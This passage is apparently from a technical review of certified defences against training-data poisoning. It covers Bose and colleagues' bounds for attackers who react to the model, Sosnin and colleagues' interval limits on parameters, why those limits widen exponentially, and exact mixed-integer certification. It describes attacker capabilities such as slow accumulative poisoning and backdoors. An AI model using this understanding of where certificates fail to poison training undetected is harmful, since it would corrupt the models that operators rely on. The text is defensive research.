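More voters strengthen the guarantee, but the additional ones are older, and natural drift makes them less accurate. The average loss of accuracy was mild on the headlines but would probably be greater for a fast-changing subject such as world news. Voting also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits a spam filter better than a chatbot that writes free text.

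### Attackers who react to the model

A certificate for a fixed dataset may not hold for a live stream, where the attacker can respond to each new version of the model. Wang and Chaudhuri found that attacks designed for online learning did significantly better than attacks that ignored the order of the data. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derived a bound that holds for any attacker who responds to the model as it changes.

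They assume each incoming sample is poisoned with a fixed probability ε. The attacker sees everything so far and may choose any poisoned sample from a permitted set. The defender aims to limit the model's long-run average loss ℓ.

The proof works like a bank account. The defender chooses a function λ that assigns a balance to every possible setting of the parameters θ. Suppose that for some number C, whatever the model's current state and whatever the attacker does next,

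ℓ(θ) ≤ C + λ(θ) − expected λ(next θ)

The loss in any step can then exceed C only if the balance falls. Over many steps, the rises and falls in the balance cancel, except for the difference between the first balance and the last. That difference divided by the number of steps shrinks to zero as the steps increase, so the long-run average loss is at most C. The defender therefore looks for a λ that makes C small.

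Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving 1% of the way towards each new value. The true average is 0, honest values have a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of the values are poisoned. The attacker can set each poisoned value anywhere between −10 and 10. With λ(θ) = 100θ², the condition holds for C = 0.31, so the mean squared error can't exceed 0.31 in the long run. An attacker who always sends 10 produces an error of about 0.28. The bound is therefore close to the best possible here, and an attacker who reacts to the learner can do little better than one who always sends 10.

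As with Kloft and Laskov's detector in mixed traffic, the bound doesn't grow with the length of the attack. Finding a suitable λ for a neural network would be much harder. Bose and colleagues worked out certificates only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers.

They tested the classifiers on pairs of classes from three image collections, with between 1% and 5% of samples poisoned. All three kinds of attack they tried always did less harm than the certificate's upper bound. They also applied the certificate to a simple reward model for helpfulness and correctness. This is close to the way companies use human feedback, but the certificate covered only a linear layer on top of features from BERT. It doesn't bound the effect on a language model trained on the reward model's scores.

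The operator can also use the certificate to choose safer training settings. Bose and colleagues minimise

expected loss on clean data + κ × certified loss under attack

where κ sets the importance of robustness. The settings include the learning rate and a penalty that keeps parameters small, or random noise added to each update. A large κ buys a stronger guarantee with worse performance on clean data. Since an operator rarely knows the distribution of a future stream, the researchers chose the settings on related datasets.

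The assumption about ε is as important as the small models. It lets an attacker react to the model but not decide when poisoned samples arrive, so the certificate doesn't cover Pang and colleagues' attacker, who fills a long run of consecutive batches. The certificate also limits only the average loss over time, which could stay low even if the model failed completely for one hour a month.

### Every model that training could produce

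Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, bound the parameters themselves. Their method calculates a lower and an upper limit for each parameter that no permitted attack can push it beyond. The procedure runs alongside ordinary training:

1. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value.
2. For each example in a batch, the program calculates the smallest and largest gradient that any model within the current limits could produce.
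3. It adds the worst effect that n poisoned examples in the batch could have.
4. It moves the lower limit by the most unfavourable update and the upper limit by the most favourable one, then continues with the next batch.

A prediction is safe if every model within the final limits gives the same answer. To check this, the program compares the lowest possible score of the predicted class with the highest possible score of each other class.

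The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the training run, including the order of the data, and reacts at every step. The cap n applies to each batch, so every batch can contain poison. Because the limits account for how earlier poison changes later gradients, the guarantee in principle covers sensitisation too. If the attacker can only alter examples slightly, n can be as large as the whole batch. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the trainer has to clip each example's gradient, because otherwise one example could move a parameter any distance.

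Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training* that if poison is spread at random, an operator who can't cap it in every batch can still calculate a limit that the poison in any batch is unlikely to exceed. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty, and only if the attacker doesn't control the order of the training data.

### How the limits widen

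These limits are always valid, but after many updates they can be too wide to be useful, as the curvature example shows. If the clean gradient is hx and the poison pushes by at most b in either direction, the parameter x is at most (b/h)[1 − (1 − ηh)^t] from zero after t steps, and this maximum levels off at b/h.

The interval method remembers only that x lies between −w and w. When it moves the upper limit, it has to allow for the gradient at the lower limit, even though x can't be in both places at once. The pull of the clean data then appears as an extra push outwards, and the width follows

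w(t+1) = (1 + ηh)w(t) + ηb

The calculated limit is therefore (b/h)[(1 + ηh)^t − 1], which grows exponentially. With η = 0.01, h = 1 and b = 0.05:

| Steps | True limit | Limit from the interval method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.085 |
| 500 | 0.050 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 1,048 |

The calculation is almost exact after ten steps, but after 1,000 steps, the length of Pang and colleagues' main accumulative phase, it is useless for determining where the parameter could be.

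The limits are even looser for large networks. The method chooses the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must use the same n for all of them. The limits also tend to widen exponentially with the number of layers. In a regression test on household electricity use, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues got weaker guarantees from wider and deeper networks and stronger ones from larger batches, which dilute a fixed number of poisoned examples. Raising the learning rate sped up training but also made the limits widen faster.

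Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than a trainer would normally choose, and either can reduce accuracy. Choosing the clipping level also means trading off guaranteed accuracy against ordinary accuracy. Computing the guarantees typically less than doubles the training time.

The strongest results came from adapting only part of an existing model. The researchers took a small network for classifying eye scans as normal or abnormal, and retrained its last layers on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed a new condition, and only those scans could be poisoned. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of those scans had wrong labels. Backdoors were harder to rule out. Even with no poisoned training data, tiny changes to the scans at test time reduced the certified accuracy below 50%.

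Voting can give stronger guarantees when the operator can train many models. In a test with wrongly labelled handwritten digits, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues compared their method, which needs only one model, with an earlier one that trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the dataset and has them vote. Their method never gave a better guarantee than the vote.

*Abstract Gradient Training* also describes a more exact calculation. It treats the whole training run as a single optimisation problem, a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables record which examples are poisoned and which neurons are active. The program allows each parameter only one value at a time, so it avoids the runaway growth in the table. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also takes the exact approach.

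The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the product of the network's width, its depth, the batch size and the number of steps. Two layers of 50 neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about ten million. The time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size. One compromise is to treat only the most recent steps exactly and start from looser limits for everything before them. This loses little if the effects of old updates fade quickly, but they don't fade quickly in flat directions, where slow poison does most of its damage.
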